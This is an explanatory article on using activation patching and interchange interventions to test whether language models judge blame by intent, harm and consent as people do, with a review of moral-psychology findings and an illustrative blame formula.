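# Swapping intent, harm and consent inside language models to test how they reach moral verdicts

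## What is swapped, and what could the result show?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People ask these models moral questions, and the models give verdicts, such as that an act was wrong or that a person deserves most of the blame. Human verdicts of this kind depend heavily on a few factors, including whether someone intended harm, whether harm occurred, and whether the affected person consented. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the computation inside models, can test fairly directly whether a model's verdicts depend on the same factors in the same way. They copy the internal state that seems to carry one factor from the model's run on one story into its run on another. Then they check whether the verdict changes as predicted by a causal model of human blame, which is a set of variables with rules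 for computing each from the others.

The standard story comes from moral psychology. As Young and Waytz (2013) tell it in *Mind attribution is for morality*, Grace and a co-worker are touring a chemical factory, and Grace stops to pour coffee for them both. She spoons powder from a nearby container into her co-worker's cup and takes none herself. The container holds sugar or poison, and its label may be wrong, so Grace can mistake either one for the other. Combining what she believes is in the container with what it actually holds gives four versions of the story. Cushman (2015) gives them convenient names in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*.

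| | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
|---|---|---|
| **Grace thinks it is sugar** | Benign | Accidental |
| **Grace thinks it is poison** | Attempted | Intentional |

Grace deliberately puts the powder in the cup in all four versions. Intent, which varies between the rows, refers only to whether she means to cause the injury. Harm, which varies between the columns, is whether the injury happens, regardless of whether anyone did wrong. The story never states that Grace wants her co-worker dead, so readers infer it from what she thinks is on the spoon. Cushman warns that the two-by-two design hides this kind of complexity, because the ordinary idea of intentional action combines beliefs, desires and a plan. An experimenter who swaps "intent" in the coffee story is changing what the text says Grace believes about the powder.

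Testing consent requires another version of the story, in which the co-worker knew what Grace was about to put in the cup and agreed to it. A lethal poison works badly here, because many people would deny that anyone can validly agree to be poisoned by a colleague. A milder powder works better, such as one that causes an afternoon of nausea, which the co-worker has agreed to swallow because she wants to try out a remedy. Consent can then change while the powder and the nausea stay the same. With two values each for intent, harm and consent, there are eight versions.

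Young and Waytz report that people almost universally judge the attempted poisoning worse than the accidental one. Even if a model's verdicts matched the human ones on all eight versions, we still wouldn't know how it reached them. In the attempted version, Grace "thinks that the powder inside is toxic", and in the accidental version she "thinks the powder inside is sugar". A model could rank these two correctly with a crude rule that condemns any story where "thinks" comes shortly before a word for something dangerous, without keeping track of Grace's plans or of who died. It could also be relying on memory, since psychologists have published this story and their discussion of it, and the model's training text may well contain both.

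In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that evaluations of models' moral abilities mostly check whether the models agree with human judgments on chosen scenarios. Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news outlet. Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) summarizes it, nothing about the architecture of language models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the structure of the reasoning the answer seems to reflect. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) concludes that,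 in practice, a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with no stable commitments underneath. The crude rule about "thinks", for example, would fail if someone described the poison in unfamiliar words.

The same gap exists outside morality. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a small network that always adds three numbers correctly. The network might add the first two and then the third, or it might do something else. No one can tell which from its answers alone, because every correct method gives the same sums.

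### From prompt to answer

Large language models are usually transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces as the standard design. A transformer processes a prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A coffee story of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 hidden states, and an experimenter with access to the model can record or overwrite any of them.

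Each layer changes a hidden state in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the result. Both add their output to the vector that came in. For token t and layer l,

h(l, t) = h(l − 1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t),

where h is the hidden state, a is the contribution of the attention heads and m that of the neurons. Because the vector is a running total, another name for it is the residual stream, the term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced.

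Attention in these models covers only the current word and earlier ones, so no hidden state at "toxic" can contain the co-worker's fate if the text reveals it two sentences later.

The answer comes from the last token. Suppose the prompt ends with "What Grace did was morally". The hidden state at "morally", after the final layer, determines a score for every token that could come next. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, obtain verdicts in this way from prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or with "wrong". The scores are logits, and the usual measure is the difference between two of them:

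D = logit("wrong") − logit("acceptable").

If D is 2, the model gives "wrong" about 7.4 times the probability of "acceptable", since the ratio of the two probabilities is e to the power D. Because D is graded, it can measure shifts too small to change the word the model prints.

Information from the middle of the story can affect the verdict only if attention carries it to the last token before the final layer. A swap replaces that information somewhere along the route, and what the result can show depends on where. If we copied the last token's entire hidden state after the final layer, we would transfer the other story's answer and learn nothing about intent.

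### Four kinds of evidence

An experimenter can change the text, read a factor from the hidden states, push the hidden states in some direction, or swap them between prompts. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such methods using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung, association, covers whether A and B go together. The next, intervention, covers whether changing A changes B. The highest, counterfactuals, covers whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the rung above it.

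**Changing the text.** An experimenter changes the label on the container from "sugar" to "toxic", leaves every other word alone, and compares the model's two verdicts. Two prompts that differ in one factor, and in as few words as possible, form a minimal pair. This method intervenes only on the input. It can show that the verdict depends on the edit, but not which aspect of the edit made the difference. The verdict could change because the new label changes what Grace believes, or just because "toxic" is an alarming word.

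**Decoding.** A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a factor from hidden states. For instance, given coffee stories outside its training set, a probe at layer 12 might predict whether Grace thought the powder was poison. A common form computes σ(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a probability. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the information in a form an outside classifier can extract, but this is evidence of association only. Joshi and colleagues point out that a concept can be equally easy to decode from two models even if only one of them uses it in its computation.

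**Steering** adds a direction v to the hidden state, h → h + αv, where α sets the strength. For example, v could be the average hidden state over stories with a murderous Grace minus the average over stories with an innocent one. The experimenter could add v during a neutral story and see whether the verdict becomes harsher. If it does, v affects the verdict, but it may not be the model's own variable for intent, because, as Joshi and colleagues note, a steering direction can mix several concepts. A direction that represented "something bad is going on" would also make the verdict harsher.

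**Swapping.** An experimenter runs the model on the attempted poisoning (the source prompt) and records the part of the hidden state that supposedly carries Grace's intent. The experimenter then runs the model on the accidental poisoning (the base prompt), replaces the corresponding part with the recorded one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the copied part carries intent and nothing else, the altered run combines Grace's intent to harm with her co-worker's death, a combination found in neither prompt. The model should then treat the case as it treats the intentional poisoning.

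An advantage of swapping over steering is that experimenters can predict an answer that neither original run gave. For example, the Stanford AI Lab's adding network returns 9 for the numbers 1, 3 and 5, and 15 for 4, 5 and 6. If some internal state holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying it from the second run into the first replaces a 4 with a 9, so the output should become 14. If an experimenter had accidentally copied the whole answer, the output would be 15.

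Copying a state in this way is called activation patching. It becomes an interchange intervention when the experimenter hypothesizes which variable of a causal model the copied part carries, so that the causal model predicts the new output. A successful swap shows that, on the prompts tested, replacing this part is enough to change the verdict as predicted. Joshi and colleagues place such swaps on the second rung of the causal ladder, with other interventions. They stress that a successful swap doesn't show that the part is necessary or that it is the only one involved, since other parts may also carry intent.

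Patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether that component's effect would stay the same if another component changed too (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*). If different components carry intent and harm, the effect of an intent swap on blame when nobody gets hurt may be a poor guide to its effect when somebody dies.

### Shortcuts and the two hypotheses

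The experimenter might instead have written the murderous version as "Grace maliciously spoons the powder into the cup" and the innocent one as "Grace cheerfully spoons the powder into the cup". In ordinary prose, "maliciously" tends to appear where somebody means harm and the writer disapproves. Training on such prose could teach a model only to link that word with "wrong". The model would then give the right verdict on both versions whether or not it represented what Grace meant to do. A shortcut is a cue, like "maliciously" here, that usually accompanies a factor and can determine the verdict in its place.

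All four kinds of evidence, including swapping, are vulnerable to it. The hidden states of the "maliciously" story may encode the word, Grace's intent, or both, and a swap copies whatever is in the part that the experimenter selected. Distinguishing the two requires text that contains only one of them. For example, the co-worker could joke that Grace has "maliciously" sweetened her coffee, which uses the word although Grace means no harm. A story could also show Grace's intent without any condemning word, by having her check twice that the label reads "toxic" and wait until her co-worker looks away.

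Shortcuts can also be broader than a single word, such as how unpleasant a story is overall. The request for a verdict can supply a cue too. Liga and colleagues observe that their prompt about the stolen medicine is about morality, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that shifts the answer could be responding to any of these three features.

That leaves two hypotheses about a model whose verdicts match people's. The blame-reasoning hypothesis is that the model has separable internal states for intent, harm and consent, and that its later layers combine them into a verdict roughly as a causal model of human blame does. The shortcut hypothesis is that the verdict rests on cues that usually accompany these factors, and that the states that look like intent or consent reflect those cues.

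If the model reasons about blame, an intent swap should have its predicted effect however the source story expressed the intent. Swapping between two stories with the same intent should leave the verdict roughly unchanged, even if only one of them contains the word "maliciously". If the model relies on that word instead, the verdict in both kinds of swap should depend on whether the source story contains it.

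A real model could fall somewhere between the two hypotheses. It might compute intent properly but rely on a cue for consent, or represent intent accurately without using it to reach the verdict. The first hypothesis is also specific to the human way of combining the factors. A model that weighed intent, harm and consent by some other rule would fail the test without using any shortcut, so a failed swap alone is not evidence for the second hypothesis.

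## What causal model of blame do human judgments support?

Testing whether a language model reaches moral verdicts the way people do requires a fairly exact account of how people reach them. Psychologists have measured how much intent and outcome matter to several kinds of verdict, and they have rival theories of how people combine the two, but they have much less to offer on consent.

### Belief, desire and outcome

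In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) independently varied what an agent believed, what she wanted and what happened. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or wants only to weld. She either thinks the heat will travel down the metal to the hand or thinks nobody will get hurt. The partner then either gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote eight such stories, each in all eight versions, and every participant read one version of each story. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behavior was, how permissible it was, how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment she deserved, on a seven-point scale.

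The table gives the share of within-story variation in average ratings that each factor explained. Interactions and error account for the rest.

| Verdict | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether anyone got hurt barely affected verdicts about the act. It mattered a good deal to verdicts about what the agent deserved.

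Percentages like these understate small effects relative to large ones, because in a balanced design a factor's share grows with the square of its effect. Taking square roots corrects for this. Giving Jenny both the belief and the desire changes blame (√50 + √13)/√22 ≈ 2.3 times as much as the burn does. For wrongness, the ratio is about 7.

The versions in which belief and desire agree are the familiar four: intentional, attempted, accidental and benign. In these too, blame dropped more than wrongness when an attempt failed, and rose more than wrongness when an innocent agent caused an injury.

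Belief outweighed desire for all four kinds of verdict. Cushman finds this intuitive. Serving a guest a cake you believe is poisonous is wrong even if you have nothing against the guest, but serving one you merely hope is poisonous, without believing it, is not. This helps with the coffee story, where the text changes only what Grace thinks is in the container. Cushman concedes that his readers may have inferred desires from beliefs and beliefs from desires, so the separation between belief and desire is less clean than the table suggests.

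Unexpectedly, the effects on blame were mostly additive. Standard theories held that people blame someone only for harm that she both caused and intended, which would produce a large interaction between intent and outcome. Each significant interaction explained less than 0.1% of the variation in blame. Participants gave some blame to agents who hurt someone by accident, and a lot to agents who tried to hurt someone and failed.

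Intent matters to blame when it leads someone to act, and harm matters when the act causes it. In his 2015 paper, Cushman warns against reading the two-by-two design as if people add an amount of intent to an amount of harm, because neither factor ever appears alone in the stories. If a man spends years hoping that his elderly neighbor's heart will give out, people think badly of his character, but he has done nothing wrong and the law has no punishment for him. If the neighbor then dies of a heart attack, there is a malicious desire and a death, but no link between them. A causal model of blame therefore needs a variable for harm *that the agent caused* and a variable for intent *that the agent acted on*.

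### When the harm comes from somewhere else

Cushman's third experiment in 2008 shows how much the causal link between act and harm matters for blame. This time the partner always ends up with a burned hand. Either Jenny's welding causes the burn, or the partner lets go of the metal in time and then picks up a different hot piece. Whether Jenny caused the burn now explained 56% of the variation in blame, while the share explained by her belief fell from 50% to 25%. Her belief also mattered more when she had caused the injury than when she hadn't, and this interaction explained 5% of the variation. Judgments of wrongness followed much the same pattern as before.

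In a comparison with the earlier experiments, people were more lenient toward a failed attacker when the victim was harmed in some other way than when the victim was unharmed. Cushman calls this blame blocking, and he tested it again with a pair of stories written for the purpose. A runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, mistakenly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies because he is allergic to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. In the first sample, 34.5% of participants gave the runner no prison time when the rival died, compared with 19.5% when he lived. In a second sample, the figures were 45% and 16%. Participants who did give prison time gave similar sentences in both versions. As Cushman points out, these results come from a single pair of stories. In the first sample, the overall difference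 in sentences was not statistically significant.

His explanation is that people make two evaluations that compete. One starts from a harm and looks for whoever caused it. The other starts from the act and looks at the mind behind it. As a graph:

belief, desire → evaluation of the mind → wrongness, blame

harm, agent's causal role → evaluation of the cause → blame

When hazelnuts kill the rival, people look for the cause of death, and many stop once they find it, without considering the runner's plan. If nobody dies, they have no death to explain, so they judge the runner only on his plan. A simpler theory, in which people check the cause first and the intent afterwards, also explains leniency in the hazelnut case, but it wrongly predicts that people would let the runner off when the rival lives. Most participants sent him to prison in that case.

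### Moral luck

Cushman's 2008 paper opens with two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who both lose control on a snowy road. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally badly, yet it feels wrong to fine Peter only $250 or to imprison Hal. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck.

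If people make a separate evaluation of the cause, the outcome adds to blame directly. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, doubt that it adds much. They suggest that people mostly treat a worse outcome as evidence of a worse state of mind, presuming, for example, that the driver who killed someone was paying less attention. They cite a study in which a homeowner shoots a man he finds going through his daughter's dresser. Participants blamed the homeowner less if the dead man turned out to be a burglar than if he was the daughter's boyfriend, but their belief that the homeowner should have taken more care accounted for nearly all of the difference. They also cite a meta-analysis in which the severity of an outcome had an average correlation of only 0.17 with blame and 0.08 with responsibility.

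A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 3% of the variation, much less than the 22% in Cushman's table. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two figures measure. Cushman averaged over participants before computing his shares of variation, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals. He also compared harm with no harm, whereas the meta-analysis compared more severe outcomes with less severe ones.

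There is also evidence for a direct effect of outcomes that carelessness can't easily explain. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) describes an experiment in which an agent rolls a die that can produce good, neutral or bad results for someone else. People punished the agent more when a bad result came up by chance, and it is hard to see how she could have rolled more carefully. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of when intentions matter, reports a study by Kneer and Machery in which severe harms led people to infer more negligence, and also led to stiffer penalties after the researchers controlled for that inference.

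So the graph needs a direct arrow from harm to blame and an indirect path through what people infer about the agent's mind. Those inferences include intent, since people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful (the Knobe effect). In the coffee story, a reader who learns that the co-worker died may wonder why Grace didn't check the container. Unless the text makes clear whether she took reasonable care, changing sugar into poison increases the harm and also makes her seem somewhat negligent.

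### Three theories as graphs

The social psychologist Kelly Shaver proposed one of the earliest full theories. In Shaver (1985), in *The Attribution of Causality*, blame requires a cause that reflects human agency. As Guglielmo sets out the rest, five elements determine how responsible someone is, and blame comes afterwards:

causation, awareness of consequences, intent, freedom from coercion, grasp that the act is wrong → responsibility → blame

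accepted justification or excuse → less blame

In Shaver's theory, a person can be fully responsible and not to blame at all, but *Attributions of Responsibility* (Shaver, 1985) still treats assigning responsibility as a moral judgment in its own right. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also treats responsibility as a prerequisite for blame in its work on language models. Guglielmo objects to the theory as psychology because justifications seem to overlap with its element about wrongness, and excuses with intent, so both should reduce responsibility as well as blame. Guglielmo also objects that there is no evidence that people wait to blame until they have considered the excuses. Shaver meant the theory as an account of how people should assign blame, so it is an unreliable standard for how they do.

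Malle and colleagues leave responsibility out, on the grounds that researchers have used the word for causation, duty, intent and blame itself. Their path model of blame has a fork in it:

norm violation → an agent caused it → intentional? 

if yes: → the agent's reasons → blame

if no: → obligation to prevent it → capacity to prevent it → blame

Suppose Grace poisons the coffee on purpose. People then want to know why, and a good enough reason can remove most of the blame. If she does it by accident, her reasons for making coffee are beside the point. What counts is whether she should have prevented the poisoning and whether she could have. One could write the fork in symbols like this, although the notation is a paraphrase of the graph and not an equation of theirs:

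blame = E × A × [I(1 − J) + (1 − I) × u × O × K]

E is 1 if something violated a norm, A is 1 if the agent caused it, I is the agent's intent, J is how well the agent's reasons justify the act, O is obligation, and K is capacity. u is below 1 because people blame preventable accidents less than deliberate wrongs.

The evidence for the fork comes from how people look for information. Malle and colleagues describe experiments in which participants learned of a bad event and could ask any questions before deciding who was to blame. They asked about causes first. Once they knew that a person had caused the event, they asked whether it was intentional and, if it was, about the person's reasons. When the experimenters offered information instead, participants were quickest to accept the kind that came next in the model, even with only two seconds to decide. In another experiment, people read that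 "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most of them took for an accident. They were slower to revise their blame if they then learned Eric's reason than if they learned whether he could have prevented it, as expected if learning a reason makes people reconsider whether the act was intentional. These results support the order of the questions but don't show how large any effect on blame is, and as of 2014 the only tests of the whole model came from the theorists' own lab.

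The theory of dyadic morality begins somewhere else. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray open their statement of it with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." *Gish* is not a word, but readers condemn the man anyway. In Schein and Gray (2018), *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, this is because people compare every act with one template, an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim, and condemn the act to the extent that it fits. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, turns the template into a causal graph:

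vulnerability of the victim, harmful act → suffering → wrongness

intent of the agent → wrongness

Varshney provisionally models wrongness as a function of the product intentionality × vulnerability × causality. Smashing a rock doesn't wrong it, because its vulnerability is zero. Taken literally, though, the formula would also assign no wrongness to accidental harm, where intentionality is zero, or to attempts that have no effect, where causality is zero. Varshney says people judge a failed murder more severely than an accidental killing, so the product can't fully explain their judgments.

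Varshney then adds two links that make it hard to change one variable at a time. Suffering makes people perceive more intent, and the more someone looks like an agent, the less they look like a possible victim. With these links, he no longer regards the graph as a standard causal model. Schein and Gray's definition of harm also already includes an intentional agent, so an experimenter who copied "harm" in their sense from one story to another would copy intent along with it.

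### Cases that separate the theories

Most of the theories are hard to tell apart on the four standard versions of the coffee story because they predict the same ranking. The path model, Cushman's two evaluations and the dyadic theory (if its product is not taken literally) all predict the most blame for the intentional poisoning, followed by the attempt, the accident and the benign coffee. The exception is the older attribution tradition in which Cushman places Shaver. It is usually read as implying that someone who caused no harm deserves no blame, whatever she was trying to do, and Cushman's participants clearly disagreed.

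Other stories separate the models better. In one, Grace takes the powder from a sealed packet labeled "sugar"; in another, she takes it from an open jar on a shelf of solvents. In both, she means no harm and her co-worker dies. Malle and colleagues object that Cushman's model assigns Grace little blame in either case, while theirs assigns her much more for using the jar. Schein and Gray can also explain the difference. They think people condemn risky acts, such as driving drunk but getting home safely, by picturing the harm that might follow. Recent work favors treating carelessness as a separate factor. Kupfer and colleagues report several studies that link verdicts on unintended harm to how likely the harm was and whether the agent took appropriate care.

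Justified harm also tests these models. Suppose Grace poisons a man who is holding her and her co-worker hostage. Shaver's theory makes her responsible but not blameworthy, and the path model does the same through her reasons. Cushman's 2008 model has no variable for reasons, so it would treat her much like any other poisoner. Varshney's graph has none either, but it might reach the right answer indirectly, because people see a hostage-taker as an agent and so are less likely to see him as a victim. Malle and colleagues leave open whether people would still call a justified poisoning *wrong*.

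The dyadic theory differs most from the path model when there is no victim. In the path model, any norm violation can start the process of blaming someone, and Malle and colleagues apply it even to a person who dresses the wrong way for the opera. Schein and Gray, who propose the dyadic theory, expect moral condemnation only where people perceive some harm.

### Consent

A surgeon intentionally injures a patient by cutting her open, but if she agreed to the operation, neither the intent nor the injury is a reason to blame the surgeon. On a common account in law and ethics, someone who consents gives up a claim not to be treated in a certain way, so the act no longer wrongs her. The intent and the injury are still present, so in a causal model, consent turns off their effects on blame rather than acting as a third quantity subtracted from them.

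Consent counts only if the person is capable of deciding, which rules out small children and anyone unconscious. She must also be free of coercion and know what she is agreeing to. Her consent covers only what she agreed to, so a co-worker who accepts one spoonful of the nauseating powder has not accepted three. For the most serious injuries, many legal systems don't recognize consent as a defense.

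Ordinary people seem to apply the knowledge condition rather loosely. The legal scholar Roseanna Sommers found in *Commonsense Consent* (2020) that people often think someone who agreed only because of a lie has still consented. Her scenarios included sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts. The dominant view among philosophers is that serious deception defeats consent, much as coercion does.

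This makes it hard to label stories for consent. Suppose the co-worker accepts the powder because Grace falsely tells her that a doctor has recommended it. By the textbook standard, the co-worker has not validly consented. Many of the people whose verdicts supply the human benchmark might say that she has, and also that Grace was wrong to lie. A model of how people judge would then need one variable for consent as people perceive it and another for deception.

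People also condemn some acts that everyone involved has agreed to. The standard example is consensual incest between adults, which some psychologists cite as a wrong without harm. Schein and Gray reply that the researchers decided the act was harmless, while study participants see substantial harm in it.

None of the three graphs has a node for consent, and it could go in more than one place. In the path model, consent might stop the event from counting as a norm violation, or it might enter later as one of Grace's reasons ("she asked me to"). The difference matters if the co-worker has written a note agreeing to the powder but Grace has never seen it, because the consent is real but can't have been one of Grace's reasons. Extrapolating from Cushman's results, one would expect wrongness to depend on what Grace believed about consent, and blame to depend partly on whether the co-worker had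 actually consented. Experiments offer less guidance on consent than on intent. Kupfer and colleagues mention consent once, as one of several mental states of the person acted on, and then set it aside to concentrate on the agent's mind.

### Where intent counts for less

Purity, which covers taboos about things like food and sex, used to be psychologists' standard example of a domain in which intent hardly matters, but newer studies have undercut this. Cushman (2015) contrasts serving someone a dish to which she turns out to be allergic with sleeping with someone who turns out to be your long-lost sister, and reports that people mostly excused accidental harm but usually not accidental defilement. Young and Saxe (2011) had taken such results as a sign that moral domains have distinct cognitive signatures. According to Kupfer and colleagues, however, intent counts equally for disgusting acts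 and harmful ones when participants get matching information about it, including in Iran, where purity matters a great deal. They suspect that earlier arguments confused what people feel about an act with how they judge the person who did it. Anyone who sees a stabbing feels horror whatever the attacker meant to do, but his intent still affects how we judge him.

The law offers clearer exceptions. Under strict liability, a court can find against someone without proof of a guilty state of mind. Kupfer and colleagues list drunk driving in England, selling alcohol to a minor in the United States and ordinary breach of contract. Many jurisdictions used to excuse dog owners the first time their dog bit someone, and now hold them liable from the first bite. Lawmakers often defend such rules by saying that states of mind are hard to prove, or that the owner or manufacturer is best placed to prevent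 the harm, so the rules are weak evidence about moral judgment. Test questions still need careful wording, because whether Grace is *liable* and whether she is *to blame* can have different correct answers.

Cultures also differ in how much weight they give to intent, though perhaps less than the main findings suggest. A study of ten communities found that people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies did. Some Pacific societies hold that nobody can truly know another person's thoughts, and ethnographers report that disputes there focus on actions and consequences. But in all ten communities, the weight people gave to intent varied with the scenario. Among the Turkana of East Africa, people who accuse a cattle raider of desertion discuss his motives, such as cowardice, before punishing him.

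Even the same person can weigh intent and outcome differently at different times. Adults doing another mental task still recognize that a harm was accidental, but they make less use of that information and condemn the harm more harshly. Young children give more weight to outcomes, and adults over about 60 do so to a lesser degree. Any model of human blame therefore describes a particular population answering a particular question. Most of the numbers in this section come from volunteers on an English-language website.

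### A formula with invented numbers

A test needs a definite prediction for every case, so this model of blame is deliberately simple. The variables I, H and C are each 0 or 1. I is 1 if the agent acted on an intent to harm, H is 1 if her act caused the harm, and C is 1 if the affected person validly agreed to it.

blame = (1 − C)(0.5 I + 0.2 H + 0.2 I H)

The coefficients are inventions for illustration, and nobody has estimated them from data. They give these eight values:

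| Version | I | H | Blame if C = 0 | Blame if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accidental | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Attempted | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intentional | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The factors rank in the same order as in human judgments, and their proportions are plausible. Across the four versions without consent, intent explains about 78% of the variation in blame and harm about 20%. The figure for harm is close to what Cushman found for outcome, which was 22% in verdicts of blame and 20% in verdicts of punishment. To match human verdicts of wrongness, the weight on harm would have to be far smaller.

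The formula leaves out negligence and justification. It gives Grace 0.2 for the fatal accident whether she used the sealed packet or the open jar, and 0.9 for poisoning the hostage-taker. It also merges belief with desire, and ignores how severe the harm was and what people infer about her mind from it. Nor does it include blame blocking. If the co-worker dies of something else after a failed poisoning, H stays at 0 and blame stays at 0.5, although people would probably be more lenient. Consent removes all blame in the formula, which is too strong for consensual incest and too crude for consent obtained by lying. Yu and colleagues describe the influence of factors like these as "conditional tendencies, not universal additive rules", and that caution applies here too.

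The last term, 0.2 I H, is the hardest to defend. It makes adding intent raise blame by 0.7 when someone gets hurt and by 0.5 when nobody does. The term explains about 2% of the variation in the formula, whereas the significant interactions for blame in Cushman's first experiment explained less than 0.1% each. The 5% interaction in his third experiment appeared only when the victim was harmed either way. Taken at face value, the first experiment supports deleting the term, and adding intent would then raise blame by 0.5 whether or not the co-worker drinks poison.

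## How does an interchange intervention test a causal model?

An interchange intervention tests the blame formula against a network's internal states as well as its answers. The experimenter changes one variable in the formula, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether their outputs still match.

### One swap from start to finish

The network's answers and the formula's values must be on the same scale to be compared. Suppose the prompt asks for a rating of Grace's blame from 0 to 3, and the formula's values of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Without consent, the benign version then gets 0, the accident 1, the attempt 2 and the intentional poisoning 3. With consent, every version gets 0.

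The experimenter also needs a guess about where the network represents Grace's intent. Say the guess is a specific part of the hidden state at the last token, after layer 15 of 32.

1. Run the network on the source prompt, the attempted poisoning, and save the hidden state at the last token after layer 15.
2. Run the network on the base prompt, the accidental poisoning, and pause at the same place.
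3. Replace the part that supposedly carries intent with the same part of the saved state, and leave the rest alone.
4. Let layers 16 to 32 run, and read the rating.
5. Make the same swap in the formula. I comes from the source and is 1, while H and C come from the base and are 1 and 0. Blame is 0.9, which is a rating of 3.
6. Compare the two ratings.

Neither story gets a 3 by itself. If the copied part did not affect the verdict, the rating would stay at 1, and if it contained the whole verdict, the rating would be 2. Copying from the accident into the attempt should give 0, because Grace then neither intends nor causes harm.

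Ordinary activation patching leaves out step 5. The experimenter copies a state and measures how far the answer moves from the base's answer toward the source's, often as

(patched − base) / (source − base),

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the source's answer takes over completely. A high score after layer 15 shows that something there matters to the verdict, but not what it is. For the intent swap above, the blame formula predicts a score of (0.9 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2), or about 2.3. An experimenter with no causal model in mind would have no reason to expect the answer to overshoot the source's, and might well put it down to noise.

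### Two causal models and an alignment

The theory behind the comparison, set out in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), treats the network as a causal model too. The network's variables are the numbers in its hidden states, and its attention heads and blocks of neurons are the rules that compute them. The formula is the high-level model and the network is the low-level one.

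An alignment connects the formula to the network. For each variable in the formula, it specifies the part of the network that plays the same role and a rule for translating that part's activations into the variable's values. Most of the network corresponds to no variable. An alignment for the coffee story might assign intent to part of the last token's hidden state after layer 15 and translate each vector that occurs there into I = 0 or I = 1.

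Nobody knows beforehand which vectors stand for an intent to harm, so the translation comes from the stories. In the attempted poisoning story, I is 1, so whatever vector that story produces in the aligned part counts as I = 1. This method would fail if two stories that differ in intent produced the same vector there, because no translation could be right for both.

Write N for the network and M for the causal model. M is a causal abstraction of N, under a given alignment, if

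translate(N after a swap) = M after the matching swap

for every swap that the alignment covers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that this is what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation, provided one may first redescribe the system in suitable coordinates.

They also list three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be mistaken. A swap makes the state mistaken to test whether the network uses the information. After the intent swap, the text still describes an innocent Grace, but the hidden state indicates a murderous one. If the network uses that information, its rating should be wrong in exactly the way the formula predicts.

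### Scoring many swaps

Real networks seldom fit a simple causal model perfectly, so researchers report how often the two agree. Over n swaps, interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b ← s) = M(b ← s)],

where b ← s means that one variable in base prompt b takes its value from source prompt s, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Here are five swaps of intent, with invented answers for the network.

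| Base | Source | Formula | Network | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Attempted | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Attempted | Accidental | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Benign | Intentional | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Accidental | Benign | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Accidental, with consent | Intentional | 0 | 3 | No |

The accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. The one failure has at least two possible explanations. The copied part may encode consent as well as intent, so the swap may also have copied the source story's lack of consent. Or the network may have processed consent before layer 15, too early for consent to cancel the new intent.

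Whether 80% is a good score depends on which pairs are used. In the last two rows the formula predicts no change in the rating, so a swap that did nothing would score 40%. The problem gets worse if the experimenter uses every pair. The eight versions give 64 combinations of base and source, and the formula predicts a new rating in only 16 of them, since in the others the two stories have the same intent or the base includes consent. Swapping an irrelevant part of the network would then score 75%. Geiger and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that using the same story as base and source reduces the measure to ordinary accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab reports that networks with perfect ordinary accuracy can still fall short on swaps, so it matters that the score includes pairs where the rating should change.

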